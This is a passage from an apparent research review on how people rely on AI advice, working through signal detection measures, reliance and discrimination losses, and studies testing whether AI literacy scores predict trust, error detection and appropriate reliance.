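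Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The appropriate level is the share the ideal decision-maker would have. Someone above that level overrelies and someone below it underrelies. But a person can have the right level and still side with the AI on the wrong questions, so Guo and colleagues calculate how much each kind of mistake reduces performance.

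For example, a person and an AI might disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. Given the available information, the AI has a 90% chance of being right on five of them and a 30% chance on the other five. The ideal decision-maker takes the AI's answer only on the first five. The real person takes it on seven, four from the first group and three from the second.

| Way of deciding | Expected share right |
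|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 40% |
| Always take the AI's answer | 60% |
| Ideal choice on each question | 80% |
| Take the AI's answer on seven questions, chosen ideally | 72% |
| Take the AI's answer on seven questions, as the real person did | 60% |

Combining the two sources can raise the score by at most 20 percentage points, from 60% for always following the AI to 80% for the ideal. The real person gains none of this. Taking the AI's answer on seven questions rather than five lowers the score by 8 points even if the seven are chosen ideally, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Choosing the wrong seven lowers it by another 12 points, which they call discrimination loss. The two losses are 40% and 60% of the possible gain. Telling this person to trust the AI less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

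Guo and colleagues found an extreme version of this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers failed to help because they led people to overrely on it. In the reanalysis, people did side with the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions.

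That result depends on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved, which is hard to make when every question is a different piece of text. The main analysis assumes the better choice on each question could be known in advance, so it overstates how well anyone could have done and probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The method also needs people's first answers and a value for each outcome, which few studies of AI literacy have.

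### Separating judgement from a general leaning

Signal detection theory makes a similar split with much less information. It assumes that each piece of AI advice seems doubtful to the person to some degree, and that wrong advice tends to seem more doubtful than right advice. Some right advice still seems more doubtful than some wrong advice, so the person has to choose a level of doubt above which to reject advice.

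Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is how much more doubtful wrong advice typically seems to a person than right advice, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 when both seem equally doubtful. The criterion, *c*, is how doubtful advice must seem before the person rejects it. Whatever their d′, a person with a high criterion accepts nearly all advice, and one with a low criterion rejects a lot of it.

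Peh and colleagues define both from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right advice that the person rejects. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(.50) is 0 and *z*(.16) is about −1:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

With these definitions, a positive criterion means a tendency to accept advice, and a negative one means a tendency to reject it. Berger and colleagues instead count accepting correct advice as the hit. This gives the same d′ but reverses the sign of the criterion, so a negative value in their paper means a tendency to accept advice.

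The calculation is useful because people with very different habits can be equally accurate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations were more inclined to say a theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone.

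In Benk and Miller's study, people had to detect a theme, not an error by the AI, so this shift isn't a leaning towards AI advice in the sense used above. It also isn't clearly harmful, because the baseline criterion was a very strict 1.16 and recommendations brought people slightly closer to neutral. Benk and Miller give the example of a forensic analyst looking for suspects, for whom the shift would mean more false accusations and fewer missed culprits, neither of which a comparison of accuracy would show.

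### A worked example

Pitts and colleagues gave students 14 problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. Six suggestions were wrong by design and eight were right. On average, students accepted 86.03% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 2.37% of the right ones.

The students therefore accepted 97.63% of the eight right suggestions, or about 7.81, and rejected 13.97% of the six wrong ones, or about 0.84. Together that is about 8.65 appropriate decisions out of 14, or 62%. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have made 8 appropriate decisions, or 57%, so the students beat that by less than one decision each, on average.

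For the signal detection measures, the hit rate is .1397 and the false-alarm rate is .0237. On the bell curve these correspond to about −1.08 and −1.98:

d′ = −1.08 − (−1.98) = 0.90

*c* = −½ × (−1.08 − 1.98) = 1.53

The students could tell wrong suggestions from right ones to some extent, but they were so biased towards accepting suggestions that they rarely rejected the wrong ones. With the same d′ of 0.90 but no bias towards accepting or rejecting, they would have rejected about 67% of the wrong suggestions and 33% of the right ones.

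These two figures are group averages and may not describe a typical student. Overreliance had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so some students caught far more errors than others. Because the study didn't record students' first answers, d′ also reflects their own programming skill. A student who solved every problem without looking at the assistant's suggestions would appear to have accepted all the right ones and rejected all the wrong ones.

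With only six wrong suggestions, each student's own d′ would be very imprecise. It is often impossible to calculate, because many people accept every suggestion and *z* is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A student who rejected nothing would then have a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 9, which gives a d′ of 0.13 even though she did not distinguish wrong suggestions from correct ones. Catching one error would raise her d′ to 0.80, and catching two would raise it to 1.23. Peh and colleagues advise estimating d′ across several tasks because a single lucky catch can make a poor judge look average.

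### How the AI's error rate changes the score

The 62% also depends on a number that has nothing to do with the students, which is how many of the suggestions were wrong. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *O* the overreliance rate and *U* the underreliance rate, then:

appropriate reliance = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *U*) + *e* × (1 − *O*)

In the experiment, *e* was 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, and the students had accepted correct and wrong suggestions at the same rates as before, their score would have been .95 × .9763 + .05 × .1397, or about 93%, even though they would still have accepted 86% of the wrong suggestions.

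The error rate can change which user appears better. The table adds a made-up user who is more suspicious and slightly better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 1.10). This user rejects 60% of wrong advice, but also 20% of right advice.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Accepts everything | Rates from Pitts and colleagues | Suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 93% | 79% |
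| 20% | 80% | 81% | 76% |
| 43% | 57% | 62% | 71% |

The suspicious user scores highest with an AI that is wrong 43% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, that user scores lowest by a wide margin, and the user who reads nothing scores highest. A study of AI literacy that used the less accurate AI might therefore find that people with high literacy scores rely on AI more appropriately, while a study that used the more accurate one might find the opposite, even if AI literacy increased suspicion equally in both.

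Accuracy with the AI's help depends on the error rate in the same way. Berger and colleagues give a formula for it, which assumes that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with them:

accuracy = *p*H × *p*AI + *p*H × (1 − *p*AI) × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*H) × *p*AI × *r*

Here *p*H and *p*AI are the accuracy of the person and the AI working alone, *w* is how often the person switches to wrong advice, and *r* is how often the person switches to right advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who received AI advice without explanations judged 55.5% of hotel reviews correctly on their own. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 54% with the AI's help, and the observed figure was 53.9%. In normal use that AI was right 86% of the time. The same low switching rates, which barely lowered accuracy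 in the experiment, would then have left people right only about 65% of the time, compared with 86% if they had always followed the AI.

How readily people should accept advice therefore depends on the AI as well. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best criterion. In a simplified form, which counts a lost benefit as a cost, it is:

best *c* = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(right advice ÷ wrong advice) × (cost of rejecting right advice ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice)]

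For the students, with eight right suggestions, six wrong ones and both kinds of error weighted equally, the best criterion was about 0.32. Theirs was 1.53, so they were much too ready to accept. But even with the best criterion, people with a d′ of 0.90 would have scored only about 68%. Leaning to accept therefore lowered the students' score by around 6 percentage points, and they lost the other 32 points because they couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones well enough. Guo and colleagues used a different method and found the same imbalance in the law school questions.

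If 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, the best criterion would have been about 3.3, which in practice means accepting everything. The students, at 1.53, would then have been slightly too suspicious. If accepting a wrong answer from that same AI did 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best criterion would be 0. A person with a d′ of 0.90 who used that criterion would reject a third of the right advice. Her appropriate reliance score would be 67%, against 95% for someone who accepted everything, even though her decisions would do less harm overall.

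Researchers can't directly compare raw scores for appropriate reliance from studies whose AIs had different error rates. If a paper reports the overreliance and underreliance rates separately, along with the share of advice that was wrong, readers can recalculate the score for an AI with a different error rate. This assumes that people would behave the same way with that AI, but they may not. Someone who notices several mistakes will probably check the AI more, while someone who has seen fifty right answers in a row may stop checking.

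d′ excludes a person's general tendency to accept or reject suggestions, so in theory it should hold steady through such changes, but it also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. Some of the wrong suggestions in Pitts and colleagues' study had a missing bracket, and others had a mistake in the logic of a loop. If all of them had been missing brackets, the same students might have had a much higher d′ without any improvement in their judgement.

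## Whether AI literacy scores predict trust, error detection and safer use

Few researchers have given the same people both an AI literacy measure and a task in which an AI is sometimes wrong, and those who have mostly measured literacy with self-rating scales. Researchers who used knowledge tests mostly compared the scores with people's stated attitudes, such as how much they trust AI or want to use it. A study's result therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers tested people's knowledge or asked them to rate it, and on whether they observed the outcome or relied on self-reports.

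### Self-ratings and reliance on a programming assistant

Pitts and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on appropriate reliance. They studied 432 students in computing-related courses at the University of Florida, who accepted 86% of an AI assistant's wrong suggestions while working on 14 programming problems. Beforehand, the students answered four questions about how well they understood AI systems and their limitations, so the study compares self-rated literacy with observed reliance.

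The correlation between students' AI literacy ratings and how appropriately they relied on the assistant was .03, with a 95% interval of about −.06 to .12. Even a correlation of .12 would explain less than 2% of the variation in appropriate reliance. Using the ratings to guess which students would be in the better half for appropriate reliance would give the right answer about 51% of the time.

The students also rated their programming knowledge, their confidence in programming and their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. These ratings had correlations of −.04, .02 and .04 with appropriate reliance. The first is surprising, because someone who knows Python well should be better at spotting a missing bracket or a faulty loop. Perhaps the students judged their own Python knowledge poorly, or perhaps those who knew enough didn't bother to check. Either way, self-rated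 programming knowledge didn't predict reliance, even though knowing how to program almost certainly helps. The similar result for self-rated AI literacy is therefore only weak evidence that knowing about AI is useless.

Trust was a much better predictor. Students who said they trusted the assistant more relied on it less appropriately (*r* = −.42), and each extra point on the seven-point trust scale went with a drop of 3.65 percentage points in appropriate reliance. But Pitts and colleagues measured trust after the task, so catching the assistant's mistakes may have lowered students' trust, rather than low trust helping them catch mistakes. The direction of the correlation also depends on how often the assistant was wrong, since students who trusted it enough to accept everything it said would have scored well if it had been more accurate.

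Pitts and colleagues also found that trust had a stronger negative relationship with appropriate reliance among students who rated their AI literacy higher, an effect called moderation. The table shows what their model predicts for students one standard deviation below or above average on each measure.

| | Low self-rated literacy | High self-rated literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 64.6% | 68.5% |
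| High trust | 57.4% | 57.2% |

Among students with low trust, those with high self-rated literacy do about 4 percentage points better, or roughly half a problem out of 14. Among students with high trust, literacy makes no difference. Pitts and colleagues suggest that AI literacy may help people evaluate suggestions when they are cautious about the system, and that this benefit fades as trust rises.

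A simpler explanation is that students with high trust accepted nearly every suggestion, which would leave hardly any difference between them for literacy to predict. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading it would score 57%, almost exactly what the model predicts for both high-trust groups. Low trust at the end of the task may just mean that a student had noticed some errors, so the top row of the table may describe students who were already checking the suggestions.

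The result could also be due to chance. Pitts and colleagues tested four possible moderators, and the *p*-value for AI literacy was .014, which is above the .0125 cutoff under a common correction for four tests. The finding is worth testing again, with trust measured before the task, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to use in advising students.

Another classroom study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), had a similar result. Researchers observed how students managed their use of a language model during a science task. The students' self-ratings on generative AI and on monitoring their own thinking predicted neither their behaviour nor their final performance.

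### Asking about habits instead of ability

One questionnaire that has done better is the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. People report whether they verify what an AI tells them, want to understand how AI systems work, and reflect on the wider effects of relying on AI. It is still a self-rating scale, but it mostly covers what people usually do.

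Lau and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted behavior by observing 191 adults in a fact-checking task. A chatbot showed each person six true and six false statements, and the person marked each one as correct, incorrect or unsure. Half of the statements came with a working link to a relevant page. The others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link, to reflect how real chatbots respond.

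People who scored one point higher on the scale accurately judged about 7 percentage points more of the statements. The scale explained 6% of the variance in accuracy, a correlation of about .25. Someone in the top half on the scale would have about a 58% chance of being in the top half on accuracy. That is of little use for judging an individual, but clearly better than the 51% for the students' ratings of their own AI literacy.

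The detailed results make it harder to explain why people who scored higher on the scale were more accurate. If they were better at checking evidence, they should have had an advantage when the link led to a relevant page, but in those cases the relationship was small and not statistically significant (*p* = .12). Their advantage was clear when there was no useful link, with each extra point on the scale going with about 10 percentage points more accuracy. Lau and colleagues think the high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, although the instructions said people didn't need search engines or other AI tools.

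High scorers may also just have been more willing to commit to an answer. The scoring counted "unsure" as wrong, so a person who guessed would score higher on average than an equally ignorant person who chose "unsure". Economists had the same problem with "don't know" answers on financial literacy tests. Yet "unsure" can be a sensible response to a claim with a broken link, and someone who leaves such a claim out of a report avoids a possible error. Calculating d′ and response bias separately would help show whether high scorers could tell true statements from false ones.

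Participants' reports of their own checking leave it unclear whether high scorers were more accurate because they checked more. High scorers reported verifying more of the statements, but the scale explained only 2% of the variance in these reports. The relationship would probably be stronger if checking were the main reason for their accuracy, though a single question about how much one checked is a crude measure. The main analysis also included no other predictors, so general knowledge or education might explain some of the relationship between scores and accuracy.

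Even with these doubts, the study is a reason to ask people about their habits if a questionnaire is the only option.

### When a little knowledge goes with more bias

All of these correlations measure straight-line relationships, but the true relationship may be curved. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other information, and for its opposite, algorithm aversion. Participants in the experiment had to identify something in a national security scenario, so Horowitz and Kahn could observe their decisions instead of asking about them.

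People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. They registered their plan before collecting the data, so they could not have found the curve in the results and then presented it as a prediction.

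A correlation can miss a curved relationship like this one. Suppose that beginners and experts both accept 30% of an AI's wrong answers, while people with some knowledge accept 50%. If the three groups are the same size and evenly spaced on a literacy test, the correlation between literacy and overreliance is exactly zero, even though the two are clearly related. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, the bias levelled off at high levels of knowledge, so their curve is less symmetrical than this example, but a straight line would still describe it badly.

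It would also mean that a short course for complete beginners could do harm, by making them confident enough to accept AI advice without teaching them enough to question it. That is a guess based on comparing different people, and following the same people as they learn might show something else. Horowitz and Kahn also describe the difference between their groups as "AI background", which covers experience as well as knowledge, so the curve can't be attributed to the kind of knowledge a test would measure.

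*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and showed less automation bias. This fits the idea that knowledge eventually helps. The study suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce that risk. However, it compares two groups rather than people with different literacy scores. Officers in training differ from the public in age, education and how they were selected, and any of these might explain the result.

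### Judging one's own work with an AI

Knowing how well you have done with an AI's help is a skill closely related to calibrated trust, because someone who thinks their work is nearly perfect has little reason to check it again.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied this skill in 246 adults in the United States. (They are unrelated to the Fernandes group that pooled the financial literacy studies.) Each person answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT open alongside, and had to send it at least one message about each problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

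Participants got 13.0 of the 20 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts, so people working with it did slightly worse than if they had copied all its answers. Both scores were well above the 9.5 that an earlier sample scored without AI. Participants also thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, about four too many. Before the task they had guessed 16.5 on average, so working through the problems with ChatGPT did not make their estimate more accurate.

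At the end, everyone completed the self-rating scale SNAIL. The table shows how its three parts correlated with what people had done.

| Part of SNAIL | Overestimating one's score | Problems solved | Average confidence | Telling own right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .21 | −.06 | .13 | −.10 |
| Critical appraisal | .10 | .06 | .25 | .03 |
| Practical application | .05 | .06 | .24 | .05 |

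The study's claim that higher AI literacy goes with less accurate self-assessment rests on the correlation of .21. It means that someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their score by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for the average person. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues call these correlations small and advise caution. For the other two parts of the scale, the correlations with overestimation were too small to distinguish from zero.

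The last column, which is more informative, is based on how often a person was more confident about an answer they had got right than about one they had got wrong. Guessing would give 50% and the average was 62%, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong. Self-rated literacy had no clear relationship with this ability (discrimination, in signal detection terms), but higher scores on all three parts of the scale went with higher confidence in general (a difference in response bias).

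This also explains why they were less accurate about their total. Nearly everyone was overconfident on this task, so extra confidence moved people's estimates further from the truth. On problems where people underestimate themselves, the same extra confidence would have made the high scorers look better calibrated. The study therefore doesn't show that technical understanding damages self-assessment. People also filled in SNAIL after the task, so some may have rated their AI skills highly because they thought they had just done well with ChatGPT.

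Self-rated literacy did not predict the number of problems solved, which isn't surprising given how participants used ChatGPT. By their own account, 59% relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking its answer. The logs support this, since about three-quarters of the messages were copies of the problems. When most people submit the AI's answers, their scores depend mainly on how good the AI is, so differences in literacy can have little effect.

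Self-ratings of AI literacy and knowledge tests seem to relate to trust in opposite ways. Among the programming students, those who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the assistant slightly more (*r* = .15), even though it was wrong on six of the 14 problems. Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested people's knowledge instead, and found that those who knew more about how AI produces its outputs trusted generative AI less. Both results make sense if self-ratings partly measure enthusiasm for AI. A company that screened its staff with a self-rating scale might pick out the people most inclined to believe a chatbot.

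### Why wanting to use AI isn't misuse

The largest set of results from knowledge tests is about who wants to use AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of receptivity, defined as a person's inclination to use AI. Six of the studies tested people's knowledge with either 25 or 17 multiple-choice questions, and the other compared countries. The outcomes were stated preferences or self-reported use, so none of the behaviour was observed.

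Most people expect those who know more about AI to want it more. In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted this, and all 36 executives whom Tully and colleagues asked at a European insurance company said that they would aim AI products at customers with high AI literacy. The studies found the opposite. Converting the published statistics to correlations gives the following for four of them:

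| People | What they reported | *r* with tested literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for writing assignments | −.23 |
| 401 adults | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −.28 |
| 1,006 adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −.32 |
| 1,000 adults | General openness to AI products | −.07 |

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know little about AI are more likely to see it as magical. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may feel awe when it does, and so may want to use it. In one study, people with lower literacy rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, yet they were more open to using it. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more preferred AI.

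It would be easy to read these results as showing that ignorant people use AI unsafely, but the measures don't support that. The students chose from five ways of using a chatbot for an assignment:

1. not using it
2. using it for ideas
3. having it write a first draft and then rewriting that
4. having it write the whole assignment and then fact-checking it
5. submitting its work unchanged

A higher score means more use of AI, and only the last option clearly describes careless use. Someone who would check every fact scores 4, while someone who would take a false idea from the chatbot and build an essay on it scores 2. When Tully and colleagues looked only at whether students would use the chatbot at all, students with lower literacy were still the ones more willing to use it.

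The measure of past use is an even poorer indicator of misuse. It counted harmless activities, such as using a meditation app every week, along with the use of sleep apps, image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and writing assistants.

A rough formula shows what is missing:

expected harm = answers used × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted × harm per accepted error

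Receptivity is somewhat relevant to the first term. People with low literacy may ask an AI more questions but could still come to less harm if they ask about recipes or use systems that are rarely wrong. Someone with high literacy who uses AI less could do more damage by using it to write software for a hospital. The formula also leaves out the benefits of using AI, which people lose when they refuse its good advice.

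Questionnaires about outcomes can make careful users look bad. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students and sorted them into four types by how they said they relied on language models. AI literacy, measured with short survey scales, predicted which type a student belonged to. But the "strategic" students, who were the most deliberate and critical, scored lowest on every outcome. Many of the outcome questions were worded like "I use generative AI tools to achieve X". A student who writes her own argument and uses a chatbot only to check her citations has to disagree with many such statements, however good her essay is. Hossain concludes that the questions measured AI use, not writing quality.

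None of these researchers observed whether people put private data into a chatbot or let an AI's error through in their actual work. They observed behaviour only in short exercises where a mistake had almost no consequences for the participants. The studies therefore contain no direct evidence on whether AI literacy scores predict safer use in daily life. The nearest evidence for the office worker with the invented council report comes from students reading Python and adults judging twelve statements.

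### How unreliable measures shrink correlations

Someone could defend AI literacy scores by arguing that the correlations are low because the measures are poor. Random error does shrink correlations, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If AI literacy and error detection truly correlate at .30, and the literacy measure has a reliability of .80 and the task a reliability of .50, the expected correlation is:

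.30 × √(.80 × .50) = .30 × .63 = .19

The true correlation of .30 explains 9% of the variance, while the observed correlation of .19 explains less than 4%. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 at the usual level of significance, but about 215 to detect one of .19. A study of 100 people could therefore easily miss a relationship that would matter in practice.

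Unreliable measurement may well have lowered the correlation in the fact-checking study. Scores on the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale correlated at .65 when people took it twice, two weeks apart. Lau and colleagues don't report a reliability for the twelve-statement task. If it was .50, correcting for unreliability in both measures would raise the observed correlation from .25 to about .44. That estimate is optimistic because the correction also scales up any part of the correlation that comes from general knowledge or a willingness to guess.

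The same defence doesn't work for the programming study. The four literacy questions had an alpha of .88. Pitts and colleagues don't report the reliability of the reliance score, but the spread of the students' results allows a rough estimate. If every student had had the same 86% probability of accepting each wrong suggestion, chance alone would have given their overreliance rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was nearly 26 points, so the students really did differ in how likely they were to accept wrong suggestions. Kuder–Richardson 21, a standard formula for estimating reliability from such figures, gives about .83 for the overreliance rate, and a similar calculation gives about .76 for appropriate reliance as a whole.

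Correcting for attenuation with these reliabilities raises the correlation only from .03 to about .04. The students might have been less consistent across different days and tasks, but a true correlation of .30 would appear as .03 only if the reliance score had a reliability of about .01. A score that unreliable could not have correlated at −.42 with trust.

The correlation may also have been lower because all the students were taking computing-related courses, so they probably differed less in AI literacy than the public does. If nearly everyone in a study understands AI fairly well, the study can't show much about the effect of poor understanding.

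### Whether the null results count against AI literacy

The correction for attenuation adjusts only for random error. A scale that consistently measures the wrong thing can still have excellent reliability, and the correction won't fix that. Self-ratings of AI literacy seem to have this problem, since they correlated with knowledge tests at only .055 in Verí's pooled result.

A study of 432 students who rate their own AI literacy can't show whether knowledge of AI helps people rely on it appropriately. Suppose knowledge does help, with a strong correlation of .50, and self-ratings are related to reliance only through knowledge. Because self-ratings correlate with knowledge at .055, their expected correlation with appropriate reliance is .055 × .50, or about .03, which is what Pitts and colleagues found. If knowledge made no difference, the expected correlation would be 0, and a researcher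 would need about 8,700 students to tell .03 from 0 with reasonable certainty.

The match with .03 is partly luck, because Verí's figure comes from German-speaking adults and a longer scale. Zhang and colleagues found somewhat higher correlations among teachers in Taiwan, averaging about .15. With that average, the expected figure would be about .07, which is also within the uncertainty around the students' result.

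The next table groups the main comparisons by how the researchers measured AI literacy and outcomes such as trust and error detection. It includes Jin and colleagues' study of 83 students who analysed healthcare data with a chatbot.

| Study | AI literacy | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rated | Observed appropriate reliance | *r* = .03 |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Self-rated | Observed management of AI use | No prediction |
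| Fernandes, Villa and colleagues | Self-rated | Observed error in estimating one's score | *r* = .21 for technical understanding |
| Lau and colleagues | Self-rated habits | Observed accuracy in fact-checking | *r* ≈ .25 |
| Horowitz and Kahn | "AI background" | Observed decisions | Curved relationship |
| Jin and colleagues | Tested | Observed performance with a chatbot | Standardised coefficient of .22 |
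| Klein-Avraham and colleagues | Tested | Reported trust | Lower trust with more knowledge of some kinds |
| Tully and colleagues | Tested | Reported use and stated preferences | Lower receptivity with more knowledge |

All the null results come from studies in which people rated their own understanding or ability. They are good evidence against using such ratings to decide who can work with AI unsupervised. We can infer very little from them about whether knowledge predicts appropriate reliance, because none of these researchers gave people a knowledge test and then recorded which right and wrong AI answers they accepted. Jin and colleagues came closest, but we can't tell from their students' total scores who judged the chatbot's answers and who copied them.

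The results from knowledge tests are more encouraging, but they mostly concern how people feel about AI in general. Lower trust and less interest in using AI among people who know more about it could mean that they are better at spotting wrong answers, or only that they are warier of all answers.

A modest true relationship between tested knowledge and error detection seems more likely than none, because Jin and colleagues found a small positive relationship between knowledge and performance, and some facts about AI help people decide what to check. A correlation of .20 or .30 would fit everything in the table, but so would one close to zero if the students in that study did better because they wrote clearer prompts or reasoned better in general.

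## Other traits and conditions that could explain good reliance

Even if people who score well on an AI literacy test rely on AI more appropriately, the test is useful only if it improves on predictions from things that are easier to measure. An accountant may catch a chatbot's tax errors because she knows tax law, because she knows where her knowledge of it is weak, because she enjoys working things out, or because her firm gives her time to check. Any of these might go with a high AI literacy score, though none of them is AI literacy. Verí points out that a person can check an AI's claims carefully with little technical knowledge.

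### Knowing the subject

Someone who already knows the answer can tell that a chatbot is wrong without understanding AI. In Jin and colleagues' study of students working with a chatbot, a chart-reading test added about twice as much to the prediction of performance as the AI literacy test did.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants to see how expertise affects reliance. Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise, then judged whether tutors' comments praised students effectively. They judged 20 comments without AI and 80 with labels from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The averages below cover only the comments with AI labels.

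| | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Comments judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 69.6% | 18.1% | 71.6% |
| Lay participants | 79.6% | 10.8% | 75.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that novices overrely and experts underrely. Signal detection describes the difference more precisely. The calculated d′ is 0.40 for the tutors and 0.41 for the lay participants, so the two groups were equally poor at telling right labels from wrong ones. The tutors were less inclined to accept labels, with a criterion of 0.71 compared with 1.03. This lowered their scores because the AI was usually right. With the same acceptance rates, the tutors would have outscored the lay participants if the AI had been wrong more than about 42% of the time.

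This is weak evidence against subject knowledge as an explanation for good reliance, because the tutors don't seem to have known more than the lay participants. Without the AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of comments correctly and the lay participants judged 71.4% correctly. Perhaps the lesson taught the lay participants everything they needed. The result is a better argument against using job titles to measure expertise.

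*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more obvious expertise. It followed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, through two tournaments. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, better than either AI alone.

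Teams that were better at answering questions weren't better at using AI. Middling teams best balanced overreliance and underreliance, while one strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. But with nine teams, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

Subject knowledge can also make people's work with AI more accurate without making them better judges of AI advice, an effect this comparison leaves out. Teams kept 98% of their right first answers, so teams that knew more had fewer questions on which they needed to judge the AI.

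Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, studied subject knowledge and AI literacy together, but used self-ratings for both. They asked 85 people to find ways of cutting a household's energy bills with the help of GPT-4o. They grouped participants by whether they rated themselves high or low on each kind of knowledge, and compared the four groups on 20 measures of how people used the chatbot and what they concluded. Only one measure differed significantly (*p* = .037), which is about as many as we would expect by chance from 20 tests at the usual threshold.

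### Knowing one's own ability

A person deciding whether to follow an AI has to judge both the AI's ability and their own. AI literacy tests cover only the judgment of the AI. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge their own ability.

They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Of these participants, 493 saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the other 239 never did. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. The photographs without AI estimates gave the researchers two scores for each person. Ability was the share of faces the person put on the right side of 21. Calibration was how closely the person's confidence matched that share:

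calibration = −|average confidence − share right|

A perfect calibration score is 0. Someone who is 75% sure on average but right only 65% of the time scores −.10. About four in five participants were overconfident.

The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people who were equally good at the task, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. People with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points, while people with high ability and poor calibration gained less than 3. Calibration made no clear difference to people who never saw the AI's estimates, which suggests that calibration helped people use the AI rather than judge faces. The result held after Caplin and colleagues controlled for scores on a short reasoning test.

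Good calibration may have helped mainly by making people defer more. The AI was better than nearly everyone, and 68% of the people who used it would have done better by copying all its judgements. Caplin and colleagues argue that calibration should also help with a poor AI, because underconfident people would defer to it too much. They didn't test a poor AI, but less confident people did relatively worse on the photographs the AI got wrong, which gives the argument some support.

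He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, also found that overconfident people rely too little on AI. They gave 249 participants six logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of the six, and could then change their answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

| | Overestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Underestimated it |
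|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Relative self-reliance | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| Final answers right | 45% | 61% | 72% |

The differences are large, but the way He and colleagues formed the groups produces part of them. Suppose everyone had guessed that they got four out of six right. Those who got three or fewer right would count as overestimators, and those who got five or six as underestimators. The underestimators would look much better at using the AI, even if self-knowledge made no difference. Caplin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring calibration on photographs for which people had no AI help.

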